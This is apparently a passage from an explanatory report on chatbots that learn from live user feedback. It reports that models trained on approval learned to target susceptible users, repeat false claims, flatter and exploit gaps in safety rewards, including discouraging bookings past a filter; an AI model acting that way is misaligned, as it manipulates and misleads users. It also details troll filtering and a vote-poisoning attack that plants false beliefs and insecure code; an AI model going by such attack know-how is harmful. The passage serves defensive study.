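Some users give misleading feedback on purpose. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways to learn from helpful users while ignoring trolls. They trained a small model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 messages, about ten from each user. They then replaced half of the helpful users with different kinds of trolls.

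Their best method compares each user with the rest. It splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. It then removes users whose labels disagree with the predictions too often, followed by any remaining labels that disagree. The table shows how often the final model was wrong.

| Users who labelled the messages | No filtering | Filtering users and messages |
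|---|---|---|
| All helpful | 4% | 5% |
| Half trolls who usually reverse the label | 31% | 12% |
| Half trolls who often label at random | 16% | 8% |
| Half trolls who call everything safe | 21% | 10% |
| Half trolls who send only subtle unsafe messages and call them safe | 21% | 28% |

Filtering worked well against most trolls and did little harm when there were none. But it worsened the results in the last row, where trolls sent unsafe messages that were hard to recognise. The models that checked the labels had learned from the same corrupted data, so the method is least reliable against the most skilful trolls.

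Trolls are common enough to matter. In a sample of people's messages to BlenderBot 3, paid workers judged 31% to be poor, and 42% of those poor messages to be rude or inappropriate. Methods that considered a user's other messages also detected trolls better in these real conversations than methods that didn't.

Preferences are harder to filter than safety labels. A message often has a reasonably clear safety label, but there is no correct answer to which of two jokes is funnier. A sincere user with unusual tastes can disagree with the majority as often as a troll does, and a filter that removes both will make the chatbot worse for people with those tastes. The filter also needs some history from each user, so it can't screen a new user's first choice if the chatbot updates right after it.

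In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that one attacker with ordinary access could teach a model false information through prompts and votes. They trained models with 7 billion weights on simulated feedback from one attacker mixed with ordinary feedback. On multiple-choice questions about invented subjects, the rate at which a model chose false claims rose from 5% to as much as 65%. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

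Adding more ordinary feedback gave little protection. With false financial news, the model chose the false claim 34% of the time without hostile votes and 73% of the time after training on 100 hostile votes, even when those were mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that hostile votes all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and doesn't push it back. The number of hostile votes therefore mattered more than their share. Limiting how many votes each person can contribute should help more than collecting extra votes, though an attacker could open several accounts.

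The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. False claims about invented subjects and news didn't appear in its open-ended answers at the usual amounts of feedback, but they appeared in 16% of answers when the attacker supplied half of 10,000 training examples. Code was more vulnerable, and the model wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues describe DPO as about as vulnerable as KTO, but their figures for DPO were only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. They couldn't test the private safeguards of commercial services, so the experiments don't show how easily someone could attack a public assistant this way.

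### What safeguards cost

Developers can slow the updates, separate users from one another, limit how much the model changes, or add rewards that don't depend on approval, but each option gives up some of the benefit of training on live choices.

| Safeguard | Cost in speed | Main weakness | Does it bring back developers' criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Each update waits for the tests | Tests can miss problems that nobody anticipated | Yes, in what the tests measure |
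| A copy for each user | No waiting, but each copy learns from only one person | Can reinforce that person's mistakes | Not necessarily |
| A limit on drift from a reference model | Each choice can change the model less | Keeps the reference model's faults | Indirectly, through the choice of reference |
| Separate safety rewards | More computing for each update | Other rewards can outweigh them, and the model can exploit gaps | Yes, in how people or judges define safety |

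Of these, only tests and separate rewards directly address the difference between what users approve of and what benefits them, because both use a standard other than approval. Someone has to describe that standard or choose people to apply it.

Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that tests needn't take weeks, but they have to be designed to detect the right problem. OpenAI's user trial took extra time, and its result was still wrong. A model that updates continuously is also harder to restore, because its developers need saved versions and going back to one discards anything useful the model has learned since. The 2016 chatbot's large learning rate would make frequent checks even more important, because a single step could damage older abilities.

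Giving each user a personal copy of the model keeps one user's hostile votes from affecting everyone else. Each copy also follows its own user's choices instead of an average of people's tastes, but the gain in quality may be small. In *PRISM-X*, people picked the personalised model's first reply 31.8% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the model trained on pooled ratings, and rated conversations with the personalised model only 1.5 points higher out of 100. The personalised model was a shared model with a small learned description of each person, so fully separate copies might do better or worse.

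Personalisation can also make approval a worse guide. Williams and colleagues expect that training a separate model for each user would strengthen the effects they found, because a model serving one susceptible person does not need to identify who is susceptible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models without changing any weights, by placing a matching user profile just before the question.

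KTO already limits how far a model drifts from its reference model, but models trained with it still learned to target susceptible users and repeat false claims. Such a limit is easy to apply during training and doesn't need a list of bad behaviours, but tightening it would slow useful learning as well as harmful learning. If the reference model is already sycophantic, as the open models were before preference training, staying close to it also preserves the sycophancy.

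Separate safety rewards can act on every update without making users wait for a new release, but they are difficult to combine with approval. In a weighted sum, a reply's popularity can make up for a poor safety score. OpenAI thinks something similar happened with its main reward, and Meta's assistant said needless goodbyes despite separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Developers could instead count approval only if a reply first passes a safety check, much as Han and colleagues suggested for helpfulness. The filter that Williams and colleagues used worked this way. It stopped the false booking confirmations but let through attempts to discourage users from booking, because its written instructions didn't cover that behaviour, which nobody had thought of before the model did it.
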